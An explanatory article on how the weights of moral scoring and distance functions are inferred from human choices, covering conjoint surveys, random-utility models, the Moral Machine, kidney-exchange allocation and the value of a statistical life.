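# Learning the weights of a moral metric from human judgements, and the constraints on such learning

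## What a moral metric is and what its weights mean

A moral metric is a function that scores or compares people, cases or policies on several morally relevant dimensions, such as years of life gained, need and responsibility. Each dimension has a weight, a number that sets how much one unit of it adds to the result. Transplant networks use such functions to rank patients, and machine learning researchers use them to predict which of two outcomes people will prefer. The term "moral metric" is not standard, and the same functions have other names in health economics, decision analysis, moral psychology and philosophy.

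Suppose two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has three dependants and has waited one year. Patient B has no dependants and has waited seven years. They are otherwise alike. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, put dilemmas of this kind to twenty members of the American public. Someone who picks A has decided that three dependants outweigh six extra years of waiting. If each dependant counts equally, and so does each year, then one dependant is worth more than two years to that person. Suppose the same person then sees a second pair, in which A has one dependant, B has none, and B has waited five years longer. If they pick B, one dependant is worth less than five years to them.

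The two choices put bounds on an exchange rate, which is the amount of one dimension that makes up for a unit of another and is given by the ratio of their weights. Here the rate is between two and five years of waiting per dependant, even if the person never thought of a number. Decision analysts call this a value trade-off. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines it in much the same way, as the gain on one objective that compensates for a loss on another.

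A choice gives information about the relative weights only when some features favour one option and some favour the other. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample pair in which one patient has waited longer (nine years against three), has more dependants (four against three), would gain more years of life (25 against 15), and is ahead or level on the other five features. Choosing that patient is consistent with any weights that have the expected signs.

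Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) argues that someone whose choices fit no exchange rate is throwing away something they value. For example, a hospital administrator might move money to save two children instead of eight old people, then elsewhere in the budget give up one child to save two old people and another child to save three. (The essay uses these numbers with apples and oranges.) The number of children saved is unchanged, but three fewer old people are saved. The first move makes sense only if a child counts for at least four old people, while the second requires that a child count for at most two. Whatever the right rate, leaving the budget alone would have been better, provided the administrator would rather save more people of each age than fewer.

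The argument does not identify a single rate. If an administrator accepts every option below $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000, those choices fit a price of $510,000 as well as one of $590,000. The argument also assumes that the chooser can rank every pair. The post *There are no coherence theorems* disputes a stronger claim that people often base on such examples, that an agent must act as if it maximises expected utility or else risk choosing options that are worse by its own standards. A committee might regard two patients as incomparable, with neither ahead and the two not equal, and still avoid the administrator's losses by never settling for an outcome worse than one it has already passed up. Its choices would then leave a range in which no exact rate applies.

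### Scores and distances

Moral metrics come in two kinds. A scoring function gives each option a number, so that a higher number means a stronger claim or a better option. Its simplest form is the weighted sum:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + w_d x_d

Here x₁ to x_d are the option's values on d dimensions and w₁ to w_d are the weights. A dimension that counts against a patient, such as the number of past crimes, has a negative weight. With a weight of 2 on each dependant and 1 on each year of waiting, patient A scores 2×3 + 1×1 = 7 and patient B scores 2×0 + 1×7 = 7. They tie because one dependant counts as much as two years of waiting.

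Much of the research on learning moral judgements uses this form, usually inside a random-utility model, in which people choose the higher-scoring option with some random error. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applies it to the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The paper translates the characters on the road into 18 abstract features, such as being old or being a doctor, and puts a weight on each. It calls these weights a person's "moral principles". In a related view from philosophy, reasons of different strengths determine whether an act is required, forbidden or permissible. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) estimates those strengths from cases with known verdicts.

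The other kind of moral metric is a distance, which measures how different two people or cases are in the respects that matter morally, without ranking either as better. One simple distance adds up the weighted gaps between two patients. For A and B that gives 2×3 + 1×6 = 12. Their scores are equal because A's extra dependants offset B's longer wait, but the distance adds both gaps together.

Halpern (2021), in *Social choice using moral metrics*, uses "moral metric" more narrowly, for a distance between whole moral systems, meaning the patterns in how people or institutions respond to situations. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses roughly this sort of distance to compare language models with people. It computes nine numbers for each model, each measuring how much one factor in the Moral Machine dilemmas, such as age, species or the number of characters,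 shifts the model's choices. It then takes the straight-line distance between these numbers and the same nine numbers for people. Even this distance involves a choice of weights, since a discrepancy over sparing pets counts as much as an equal discrepancy over sparing the young.

### What a weight depends on

Only the ratios between the weights in a weighted sum matter. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies every score by that number and leaves the ranking unchanged.

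The ratios between weights depend on the units. If the hospital starts to record waiting time in decades, Patient B's 7 becomes 0.7, and the weight on waiting has to rise from 1 to 10 to keep B's score at 7. The weight on waiting was half the weight on a dependant and is now five times that weight, though nobody has changed their mind about any patient and the ranking is the same. The exchange rate stays the same if it is stated with its units, because two years per dependant equals 0.2 decades per dependant.

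A list of weights does not show which factor matters most unless the range of each factor is also known. Suppose a metric gives patients 2 points per dependant and 1 point per year of waiting. If patients have between zero and four dependants and have waited between zero and ten years, dependants can change a score by up to 8 points and waiting by up to 10, so waiting matters more. If the number of dependants varies as before but the waits differ by at most three years, waiting can change a score by only 3 points, so dependants matter more. For this reason, decision analysts distinguish a factor's importance weight, which is how much it matters in general, from its swing weight, which is how much the change from its worst to its best available value matters.

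Setting weights without regard to how much the options differ leads to bad choices. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) gives the example of a buyer who assigns a weight of 0.7 to price and 0.1 each to mileage, performance and style. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the buyer rescales every factor so that the worst car gets 0 and the best gets 10, the cheapest car wins easily, although it saves about 1% of the price and beats neither rival on anything else. The rescaling stretches a trivial price difference over the full scale while the weight on price stays the same. If the buyer reduces that weight to 0.179, in proportion to the narrow price range, the most expensive car wins.

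People are bad at making this correction. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, notes that people easily say health is more important than money without considering the amounts. He cites a survey in which respondents would pay only about 20% more for a car safety device that cut the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that cut it by 4 in 100,000. If the smaller cut is worth $100 and the larger $120, then each 1-in-100,000 reduction is worth $25 or $10, depending on which question the analyst asked. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared ways of asking people for weights. On an index where 0 means no adjustment to the range and 1 means full adjustment, directly stated importance weights scored 0.12 by Monat's account, and explicit trade-offs scored between 0.63 and 0.78. So a survey that asks people to rate the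 importance of each factor without specifying amounts mostly collects numbers that cannot serve as weights.

Official rules can score a factor relative to a range that changes with the group being ranked. For the most urgent liver patients in the United States, the organ allocation policy of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN, 2024) adds points for waiting time to points for blood type. The patient with the longest wait in the group gets 10 points and the others get a fraction of 10. A patient whose blood type is compatible with the donor's but not identical gets 5 points fewer than one with an identical type. If the fractions are proportional to time waited, those 5 points equal five days of waiting when the longest wait is ten days, and twenty days when it is forty. The exchange rate between waiting time and blood type then depends on who else is on the list.

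The network's plan for kidneys defines the range more clearly. The glossary in OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025) describes weights as reflecting the "relative importance or priority" of each attribute. This is too vague on its own, but each attribute also has a rating scale that sets what earns no points and what earns full points.

### What a weighted sum cannot express

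A weighted sum assumes that enough of one dimension makes up for any shortfall in another, and that a unit of one dimension is worth the same whatever the values of the rest. Morton and Fasolo, in *Behavioural decision theory for MCDA*, call the additive form a crucial part of the modeller's craft because it "disallows interactions in value between criteria".

Some apparent counterexamples can be resolved by recording a feature differently. Several of the people whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed about kidney allocation cared whether a patient had dependants, but not how many. A modeller can handle that by recording dependants as 0 or 1 before applying the weight. But two interviewees said that dependants matter only when the dependants or the patient are young. Separate weights on age and dependants can't reproduce that judgement, because how much a dependant counts depends on age.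 The modeller has to add a term that combines the two.

A weighted sum lets a high value on one feature compensate for a low value on another, even when people would not accept the trade. Most people would refuse a kidney to a patient whose body is certain to reject it, whatever else is true of that patient. But a weighted sum with any positive weight on waiting time will give that patient the kidney if the wait is long enough. The modeller has to impose the refusal as an absolute threshold outside the sum.

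Strict priority fails in a similar way. Under strict priority, the patient who would gain more years of life always wins, and waiting time only breaks ties. Suppose a modeller tries to imitate this by giving each year of life a weight of 1,000 and each year of waiting a weight of 1. A patient who would gain one more day of life then leads by about 2.7 points, so a rival who has waited three years longer overtakes them. A larger weight only moves the problem to smaller differences in life gained. If both dimensions vary continuously, no scoring function can reproduce strict priority, because each possible gain in life would need its own separate interval of scores, and the number line cannot hold that many.

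A weighted sum can imitate a strict ranking of norms if differences below some size do not count. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents respect a ranked list of norms, sets its weights this way. An agent gets a score between 0 and 1 on each norm, and β is the smallest difference that counts, for example 0.01. The lowest norm has weight 1, and each higher norm's weight is one more than the sum of all the weights below it, divided by β. With two norms the weights are 200 and 1. A difference of 0.01 on the first norm is then worth 2 points, which is more than the second norm's maximum of 1. But a difference of 0.004 is worth only 0.8, so a difference of more than 0.8 on the second norm can outweigh it. With a third norm the top weight is 20,200. Weights of that size encode an order of priority, not a considered view that the top norm matters 20,200 times as much as the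 lowest.

Strict priority is common in practice. Within each class of liver patients below the most urgent ones, OPTN sorts first by a medical score, then by blood type, then by whether the patient joined the list as a child, with total waiting time sixth. One interviewee in the study by Keswani and colleagues described a looser version for kidneys, which compares the years of life gained and considers dependants only if the years are close. This rule can produce circular preferences. Suppose "close" means within five years, and three patients would gain 10, 14 and 18 years and have two, one and no dependants. The first beats the second on dependants, the second beats the third on dependants, and the third beats the first on years. No scoring function can reproduce those verdicts, because the first patient would need a score both higher and lower than the third's. Fitting a weighted sum to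 this person's answers therefore means correcting some of their judgements as well as describing them.

### Three questions about weights

"The weight on dependants" can mean the weight that people's judgements express, the weight that an institution's decisions imply, or the weight that ought to be used. Twelve of the twenty interviewees gave reasons for counting dependants, so the weight their judgements express is above zero. Temple (2025), in *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025*, lists the ten attributes in the score that the American kidney committee was then developing. Dependants are not among them, which amounts to a weight of zero. Neither fact determines what the weight ought to be. Some interviewees thought it unfair to put people without children at a disadvantage, and they could be right even if most people disagreed. An account of what the weight ought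 to be may also include admissibility constraints, which are conditions that a metric must meet whatever the data show.

The questions are easy to confuse. Keswani and colleagues found that many interviewees, when asked how they decided, described the policy they would recommend instead. Committees deliberately use people's preferences to decide what a rule should be. In 2021 the kidney committee ran an exercise in which members of the transplant community ranked their priorities, and according to Temple it used the results to help choose its first set of weights. Moving from what people prefer to what the rule should be needs its own justification, for instance that those who live under a rule should have a say in it.

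Many people dislike putting numbers on such things. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes an experiment from 2000 in which subjects read about a hospital administrator who could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old or on other hospital needs. Most were angry that he even considered the question. But he has to spend the money on something, and the other uses may save lives too. Points systems make trade-off rates explicit. The American kidney rules that took effect in 2014 gave one point for each year of waiting and four points to anyone who had earlier donated an organ, so a past donation was worth four years of waiting. When officials or algorithms choose without a published formula, their choices still imply rates, and someone has to estimate them before anyone can check or dispute them. Asking people directly for the numbers does not work well.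 Many of the kidney interviewees said that adding up weighted factors came closest to how they decided, but when asked for the weights, they could say only which factors counted for more, not by how much.

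## Estimating weights from choices between described cases

People can usually say which of two patients should get a kidney, even if they cannot say how much having a dependant should count against a year of waiting. Researchers therefore tend to collect such choices and infer the weights from them. The usual tool is a conjoint experiment, a survey in which people choose between profiles that combine several attributes. The researcher picks the attributes, which become the dimensions of the metric, and a few possible values ("levels") for each. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) describes the standard design, in which the researcher draws the levels of each profile at random and asks every respondent to choose between two or more profiles, often several times.

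Drawing the features of each case at random makes it possible to estimate a separate weight for each feature. If every patient with dependants in the survey were also young, a preference for those patients could come from either feature, and more answers would not show which. Any feature that the researcher leaves out of the survey gets a weight of zero, whatever the respondents think of it.

### From choices to weights

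The next step is to fit a random-utility model. Let a and b be the lists of feature values for two patients and w the list of weights, so that w·a is the weighted sum for patient a. The most common model is the logistic form of the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·(a − b)))

Two patients with equal scores each have a 0.5 probability of being chosen, and the probability of choosing a approaches 1 as a's lead in score grows. Inverting the formula gives a's lead as the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing a.

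Suppose 73% of respondents choose a patient who would gain ten more years of life than an otherwise identical rival. The odds are 73 to 27, and their logarithm is about 1.0, so each extra year has a weight of 0.10. If the rival has one more dependant, the share choosing the first patient falls to 62%, and the log-odds fall to about 0.5. The dependant therefore has a weight of 0.50, equal to five years of life. With these weights, the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(10 × 0.10 − 0.50))) = 0.62.

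In a real survey the pairs vary much more, and usually no set of weights reproduces all the percentages. The researcher looks for the weights that make the observed answers as probable as possible. Let yᵢ be 1 if the respondent picked the first option in question i and 0 otherwise, and let Pᵢ be the model's probability for that option. The likelihood of all the answers is the product, over all questions, of

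Pᵢ^yᵢ × (1 − Pᵢ)^(1 − yᵢ)

and a computer searches for the w that makes this product largest. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, give a small example. Out of 100 people asked about each pair, 63 prefer patient a to b, 72 prefer a to c, and 58 prefer b to c. The best-fitting model predicts 64, 71 and 59. It cannot match all three figures, because three patients have only two independent gaps in score between them.

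The probit model, which goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in the 1920s, replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal distribution, so that P(a over b) = Φ(w·(a − b)). With the same 73% and 62%, it gives weights of about 0.061 per year and 0.31 per dependant. Both weights are much smaller than the logistic ones, but a dependant is still worth about five years.

### Why the size of the weights has no meaning of its own

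The weights shrank because the two models assume different amounts of random error. In a random-utility model, a person chooses a if a's score plus some error exceeds b's score plus some error. If s is the typical size of the errors, the logistic formula becomes

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·(a − b)/s))

Doubling both w and s leaves every probability unchanged. The answers therefore determine only w/s, so software sets s to 1. Because s cancels out in the ratio of two weights, unlimited data would identify the exchange rates between weights but not their overall size.

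Suppose one person's estimated weights are 0.10 for a year and 0.50 for a dependant, and another's are 0.20 and 1.00. Both people treat one dependant as equal to five years. The second person may care twice as much about both dimensions or may make errors half as large, and their choices look the same in either case. Comparing raw weights between groups is therefore risky. A group that hurries through the survey, and so makes larger errors, will seem to care less about every dimension even if its exchange rates are the same as everyone else's.

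Yet the method needs these errors, because someone who answered with perfect consistency would reveal only bounds on an exchange rate, such as "between two and five years per dependant". The likelihood of their answers would keep rising as the weights grew, so no set of weights would fit best. When people do err, the frequency of each answer shows how close the options are, provided that errors become rarer as the gap in score widens. In pooled data, disagreement between people also counts as error, so a 62% majority could mean that everyone hesitates, or that 62% are certain of one answer and 38% of the other.

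### Average effects and the Moral Machine

Many conjoint studies report the average marginal component effect instead of estimating weights. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) introduced this measure to political science. It is the difference between how often people choose profiles with one level of an attribute and how often they choose profiles with another, averaged over everything else in the profiles. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) explains that a survey has too many combinations of attributes to estimate the effect of each combination separately. Averaging avoids that problem, and because the levels are assigned at random, the researcher needs no theory of how people combine them.

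The best-known moral study of this type is the Moral Machine, a website opened in 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Each session had 13 dilemmas, with one to five characters on either side. Two dilemmas tested each of six attributes: species, number of characters, age, sex, fitness and social status. The thirteenth was entirely random. The dilemmas also varied whether the car had to swerve, whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

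The largest effect was for sparing humans over pets, followed by sparing more characters and sparing the young. The effect of age was 0.49, which means that visitors spared the younger group about 75% of the time, since every age dilemma was a choice between a younger group and an older one. The smallest effect, 0.06, was for letting the car stay on course, which visitors chose 53% of the time. Nearly half a million visitors also filled in a survey about themselves, and none of the six traits the researchers examined, such as sex, income and religiosity, reversed the direction of any preference.

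Awad and colleagues then grouped the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents by their nine effects, and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places under French influence. The preference for the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern. People in the Southern cluster also had stronger preferences for women and for the fit, and a weaker preference for humans over pets. More careless clicking in one region cannot explain this pattern, because it would shrink all of that region's effects, not raise some and lower others. But the respondents were self-selected, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers against treating the results as the final word on what societies prefer.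 Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, also attribute the apparent preference for unequal treatment to the forced choice.

The nine effects are not weights, because they also depend on which cases the survey compares. In the kidney example, a dependant has a weight of 0.50 whoever the rival is. If two patients are otherwise identical, giving one of them a dependant raises that patient's chance of being chosen from 50% to 62%. If the rival would gain 30 more years of life than the patient, the same dependant raises it only from 5% to 8%. The average effect of dependants will therefore be larger in a survey full of close contests than in one full of lopsided contests, even if both groups of respondents have identical weights.

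The Moral Machine's estimated effects depend heavily on the mix of dilemmas. Its main results exclude dilemmas in which, for example, both groups are young. Each group in such a dilemma has an even chance of being spared overall, so the choice adds nothing to the difference between young and old. Awad and colleagues calculate that including these dilemmas and giving them equal representation would halve five of the nine effects. The effect of age would drop from 0.49 to about 0.25 even if everyone's judgements stayed the same. The same problem arises when a survey's profiles differ from real cases. Most conjoint experiments make every profile equally likely, and de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2021), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, found that the effects can differ substantially when the profiles follow a more realistic distribution.

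Some of the researchers who popularised average effects have since returned to estimating weights. In *Learning Preferences from Conjoint Data*, Acharya, Hainmueller and Xu (2026) fit a random-utility model in which a neural network predicts each respondent's weights from their characteristics. Unlike average effects, this model provides exchange rates and shows how they vary across a population.

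A random-utility model can still have the wrong form. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, fitted one to 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions about which of two groups of pedestrians a car should spare. It had 22 parameters: a value for each of the 20 types of character, a penalty for swerving and a penalty for crossing illegally. It predicted choices better than a neural network with over 3,000 parameters on small samples, but worse on large ones, so people were following regularities that adding up fixed values left out. Adding terms for differences between the two groups, such as sex or age, closed much of the gap, but a character then no longer had one fixed value.

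### Weights for a kidney exchange

Freedman and colleagues took the method from the choice of attributes through to an allocation algorithm for kidney exchange, in which patients with a willing but incompatible donor swap donors. The algorithm searches for the set of swaps that yields the most transplants, and often several sets tie.

To find out which attributes could break the ties, the researchers asked 100 people recruited online to name four that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. They discarded attributes that the existing algorithm already used, such as medical compatibility, and any that more people opposed than supported. Most participants did not find race acceptable. Age had 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, although the instructions had given it as an example. Health-related behaviour had 53 in favour and general health 44. The researchers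 kept only these three, so dependants, which came fourth with 18 in favour and 5 against, got no weight. They were left out because few people thought of them unprompted, not because people objected to them.

Each attribute had two levels: aged 30 or 70, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. Combining these levels gives eight possible patients and 28 pairs. Another 289 people judged all 28 pairs, giving 8,092 choices. Half of the people saw each pair in reverse order, to cancel any effect of position on the screen.

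| Patient | Chosen in | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rare drinker, healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, rare drinker, past cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, frequent drinker, healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, rare drinker, healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, frequent drinker, past cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, rare drinker, past cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, frequent drinker, healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70, frequent drinker, past cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

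The scores come from the original Bradley-Terry model, where the probability of choosing a over b is a's score divided by the sum of both scores. The logarithms of the scores correspond to weighted sums. Being 30 instead of 70 adds between 2.2 and 2.7 to the logarithm, depending on the rest of the profile. The increase is between 1.8 and 2.3 for rarely drinking, and between 1.1 and 1.4 for having no history of cancer. These ranges are fairly narrow, so a weighted sum describes the answers quite well, with youth counting for about twice as much as the absence of past cancer. The weights apply to the particular levels used in the survey, and a more dangerous cancer would presumably have had a larger weight.

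Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties. The algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the solution of that size with the highest total score. They thought it inappropriate to let the scores reduce the number of transplants, because they had not asked people to weigh two patients of one kind against three of another.

In 20 simulations of five years each, the ordinary algorithm matched about 62% of patients whatever their profile. The version that used scores to break ties also matched about 62% overall, but it matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all of the change was among patients who are hard to match because they have blood type O or their donor has type AB.

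The researchers also replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, and found very little difference in who was matched. This is reassuring, because adding up the original scores is hard to justify. Scores of 1 and 0.236 for the two top-ranked kinds of patient mean that people chose the first over the second about 81% of the time, not that they thought the first patient's life four times as important. The choice of scores can also change which solution has the higher total. With the original scores, treating one top-ranked and one bottom-ranked patient beats treating two second-ranked patients, by 1.003 to 0.472. With the evenly spaced scores, treating the two second-ranked patients wins, by 1.998 to 1.993. Respondents chose only between individual patients, never between pairs, so their answers can't show which result is right.

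A single set of scores also hides disagreement among the 289 respondents. A follow-up paper, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020), used the same answers to estimate a distribution of weights across people. Whenever a new patient and donor join the simulated exchange, the algorithm draws a new set of weights from that distribution and uses it to rank the possible recipients of the donor's kidney. With this method, the patients who received kidneys were, on average, higher in the rankings the algorithm had drawn. Whether a rule should pool people's weights or sample from them is a separate question.

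### One person's weights from a few answers

A tool that predicts an individual's judgements needs that individual's weights, but each person answers only a limited number of questions. The model that Kim and colleagues fitted to Moral Machine data has 18 weights per person, while a session yields 13 answers, which alone cannot determine the weights.

Hierarchical Bayesian estimation supplements each person's answers with other people's. It treats each person's weights as a draw from a normal distribution for their group, and estimates the group's average, its spread and everyone's individual weights together. The estimate for someone with few answers is close to the group average, and it moves towards the weights that best fit their own answers as they give more.

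Suppose, in a simplified case with one weight, that the group's average weight on a dependant is 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and one person's first eight answers give an estimate of 1.10, with a standard error of 0.6. The final estimate is an average of the two, in which the person's own estimate has a share equal to the group's variance divided by the sum of the two variances, or 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.36) = 0.2. The final estimate is therefore 0.50 + 0.2 × (1.10 − 0.50) = 0.62. If 96 answers gave the same 1.10, the error variance would be a twelfth as large, the share would rise to 0.75 and the final estimate would rise to 0.95.

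The model also learns which weights correlate across people. If people who value infants highly also tend to value pregnant women highly, a person's answer about one is evidence of how much they value the other.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on people drawn from a pool of 10,000 visitors. For groups of 4 to 128 people, they fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and used it to predict the other five. The predictions improved as the group grew. A model that treated each person in isolation did not improve, since it makes no use of anyone else's answers. Models that gave everyone the same weights predicted less well than the hierarchical one. The hierarchical model makes people with unusual views look more conventional than they are until they have answered many questions. Its estimates also depend on which people the researcher groups together.

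The other solution is to ask each person far more questions. In *How To Understand Your Morality, Using Data*, Over and Greenberg (2025) had 359 Americans rate the immorality of about 130 scenarios each, on a scale from 0 to 5, and fitted a separate regression for every participant. With 15 moral dimensions, the median participant's model explained 47% of the variation in their ratings. The individual weights can be misleading, though, because the dimensions overlap and a regression can attribute the effect of one to another. For example, the weight on dishonesty was zero for 14% of participants, but some of them may care about honesty and have its effect counted under a related dimension such as unfairness.

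### Letting earlier answers choose the next question

Active elicitation needs fewer questions because it chooses each one based on the answers so far. Suppose someone's answers put their exchange rate between two and five years per dependant. Asking whether a dependant outweighs three and a half years halves that range, whichever way they answer. After five such questions, the range is about five weeks wide. With a randomly chosen pair of cases, the answer would often be predictable and so wouldn't narrow the range.

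The speed depends on every answer being reliable. If the person makes a mistake on the first question, a simple halving procedure permanently discards the half that contains their true rate. Bayesian versions tolerate mistakes better because they keep some probability on every possible set of weights. They pick the question whose answer is expected to be most informative.

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) compared both kinds of procedure with random questions, using simulated people with known preferences. When those preferences were stable weighted sums, active choice predicted later decisions better than the same number of random questions. The Bayesian procedure kept its advantage when the simulated people made random errors in comparing scores, but mostly lost it when the weights themselves fluctuated from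 one question to the next. When there were ten features and preferences changed after 20 or 30 questions, active choice did no better than random questions after the change, and sometimes did worse, because it still relied on out-of-date answers. Real people sometimes reverse their judgement when they see the same pair again.

A wrong model causes similar trouble. In some simulations, active choice brought little or no benefit when people followed if-then rules, such as favouring anyone above a certain age, while the software fitted a weighted sum. Its questions are the most informative only if the model is right, and they may be poor at showing that it is wrong. Suppose a researcher later suspects that dependants matter only when the patient is young. Random pairs will include young and old patients with and without dependants, so the researcher can add a term for the combination and refit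 the model. Pairs that an algorithm chose to estimate separate weights for age and dependants precisely may include too few of those combinations to test the idea.

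## Inferring weights from decisions already made

Governments, hospitals and workers make trade-offs like those in surveys about imaginary kidney patients, but with real consequences. Analysts can estimate weights from these decisions too. A value inferred in this way is called a revealed preference. The analyst assumes that the decision-makers chose the best available option by their own standards, then solves for the weights that would make that option the best.

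Suppose a health authority divides its budget between a rural and an urban clinic. It spends x_r and x_u on them, which saves B_r(x_r) and B_u(x_u) lives, and it gives a life in each place the weight w_r or w_u. It then maximises

w_r B_r(x_r) + w_u B_u(x_u)

subject to x_r + x_u equalling the budget. At the best division, moving a dollar in either direction brings no improvement, so

w_r × B_r′(x_r) = w_u × B_u′(x_u)

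where B′ is the marginal benefit, meaning the lives saved per extra dollar. Weight times marginal benefit is equal across recipients. If an extra million dollars would save four lives at the rural clinic and eight at the urban one, the authority is treating a rural life as worth two urban lives. The size of each clinic's budget doesn't show this. The urban clinic might receive 90% of the money and still have the lower weight.

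The equation gives an exact ratio only if the authority can move money in tiny amounts. Suppose it can move only whole millions. The last million saved four lives at the rural clinic, and another would save three. At the urban clinic the last million saved eight lives, and another would save six. Since the authority did not move a million from the rural clinic to the urban one, 4w_r must be at least 6w_u, so a rural life counts for at least 1.5 urban lives. Since it did not move a million the other way, 8w_u must be at least 3w_r, so a rural life counts for at most about 2.7 urban lives. Any ratio between those bounds fits the decision. If the rural clinic had received nothing, the decision would give only an upper bound. To get a single number, analysts assume that the options vary smoothly, or they add random error to the choices, as in the random-utility model.

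### The value of a statistical life

Many governments use a revealed preference to decide how much to spend on safety. Suppose a worker accepts an extra $500 a year for a job that adds 1 in 20,000 to the annual risk of death. Among 20,000 such workers, the extra pay totals $500 × 20,000 = $10 million a year, and one more person dies each year on average. The implied value of a statistical life is therefore $10 million. This is the rate at which workers trade money for small risks, not a sum that anyone would accept for certain death.

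One worker's decision only sets a bound on that worker's figure. Someone who takes the job shows that $500 is enough, so their figure is $10 million or less, while someone who turns it down has a figure of at least $10 million. Researchers get a point estimate by comparing the pay of many workers in jobs with different death rates, adjusting for differences such as schooling and experience. *A Tale of the Tails* (Kniesner and Viscusi, 2024) puts the average from American studies at about $12 million in 2022 dollars.

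Several things can bias the figure. Dangerous jobs are often unpleasant in other ways, and if $200 of the $500 compensates for noise and night shifts, the true value is $6 million. Highly skilled workers can get jobs that are both safer and better paid, which hides part of the premium for risk. People who mind danger least are the most likely to take dangerous jobs, so their choices may understate what others would want. Workers may misjudge the risk. Someone who thinks it is 1 in 50,000 and accepts $500 is acting on a value of up to $25 million, but an analyst who uses the official death rate will record $10 million. Journals may favour some results over others, and Kniesner and Viscusi note that estimates are somewhat higher without a correction for this.

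Other behaviour implies different values for a life. Kniesner and Viscusi cite a study of American motorists in which seat belt use implied anything from $3.8 million to $17.2 million per life, depending on what the researchers assumed about the time and discomfort of wearing a belt. Motorcyclists' helmet use implied $2.9 million.

The value inferred from wage data also varies with age. Kniesner and Viscusi report estimates that rise from $6.1 million at age 18 to a peak of $14.3 million at 46, then fall to $9.4 million at 62. Income follows a similar curve over a working life, so the low figure at 18 may reflect low income more than a lack of concern about dying. The estimates stop at 62 because they cover only people of working age.

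That gap mattered in 2003, when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was promoting Clear Skies, a proposal to cut pollution from power plants. Most of the people it would save were old. One version of the agency's analysis valued every life at $6.1 million. According to the Center for Effective Government's *Graham Advises Agencies on Valuing Lives of Seniors*, another used $3.7 million for younger people and $2.3 million for those over 70. The agency based this 37% reduction on a British survey, not on wages.

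Kniesner and Viscusi calculate how such a discount, applied from age 65, changes the total. In the agency's main scenario, the policy would prevent 7,900 deaths in 2010, 6,000 of them among people aged 65 or over. At $6.1 million each, preventing all 7,900 deaths is worth $48.2 billion. With the discount, the total falls to $34.7 billion.

The public reaction was hostile. The Los Angeles Times' *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger* describes protesters wearing stickers that advertised a 37% "Senior Discount". In May the head of the EPA announced that the agency had dropped the adjustment. John Graham, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations, at first defended the general approach. Senator Joe Lieberman called it "immoral and discriminatory" in a letter included in the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Administration Policy Shows No Respect For Seniors* (2003).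 By the end of the month Graham had also told agencies to stop using the adjustment.

The uniform value prevailed even though the wage estimates above fall by about a third between 46 and 62. A government can accept that people of different ages pay different amounts for safety and still refuse to build that difference into its rules. Kniesner and Viscusi take this position themselves and, on grounds of equity, recommend the average value for the great majority of regulations.

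Giving every life the same value still involves a choice about age. By their figures, an American aged 40 can expect to live another 39 years and one aged 75 another 11.6. Valuing the two lives equally therefore makes each of the older person's remaining years worth about 3.4 times as much as each of the younger person's, whereas valuing the years equally would make the younger person's life worth about 3.4 times as much as the older person's.

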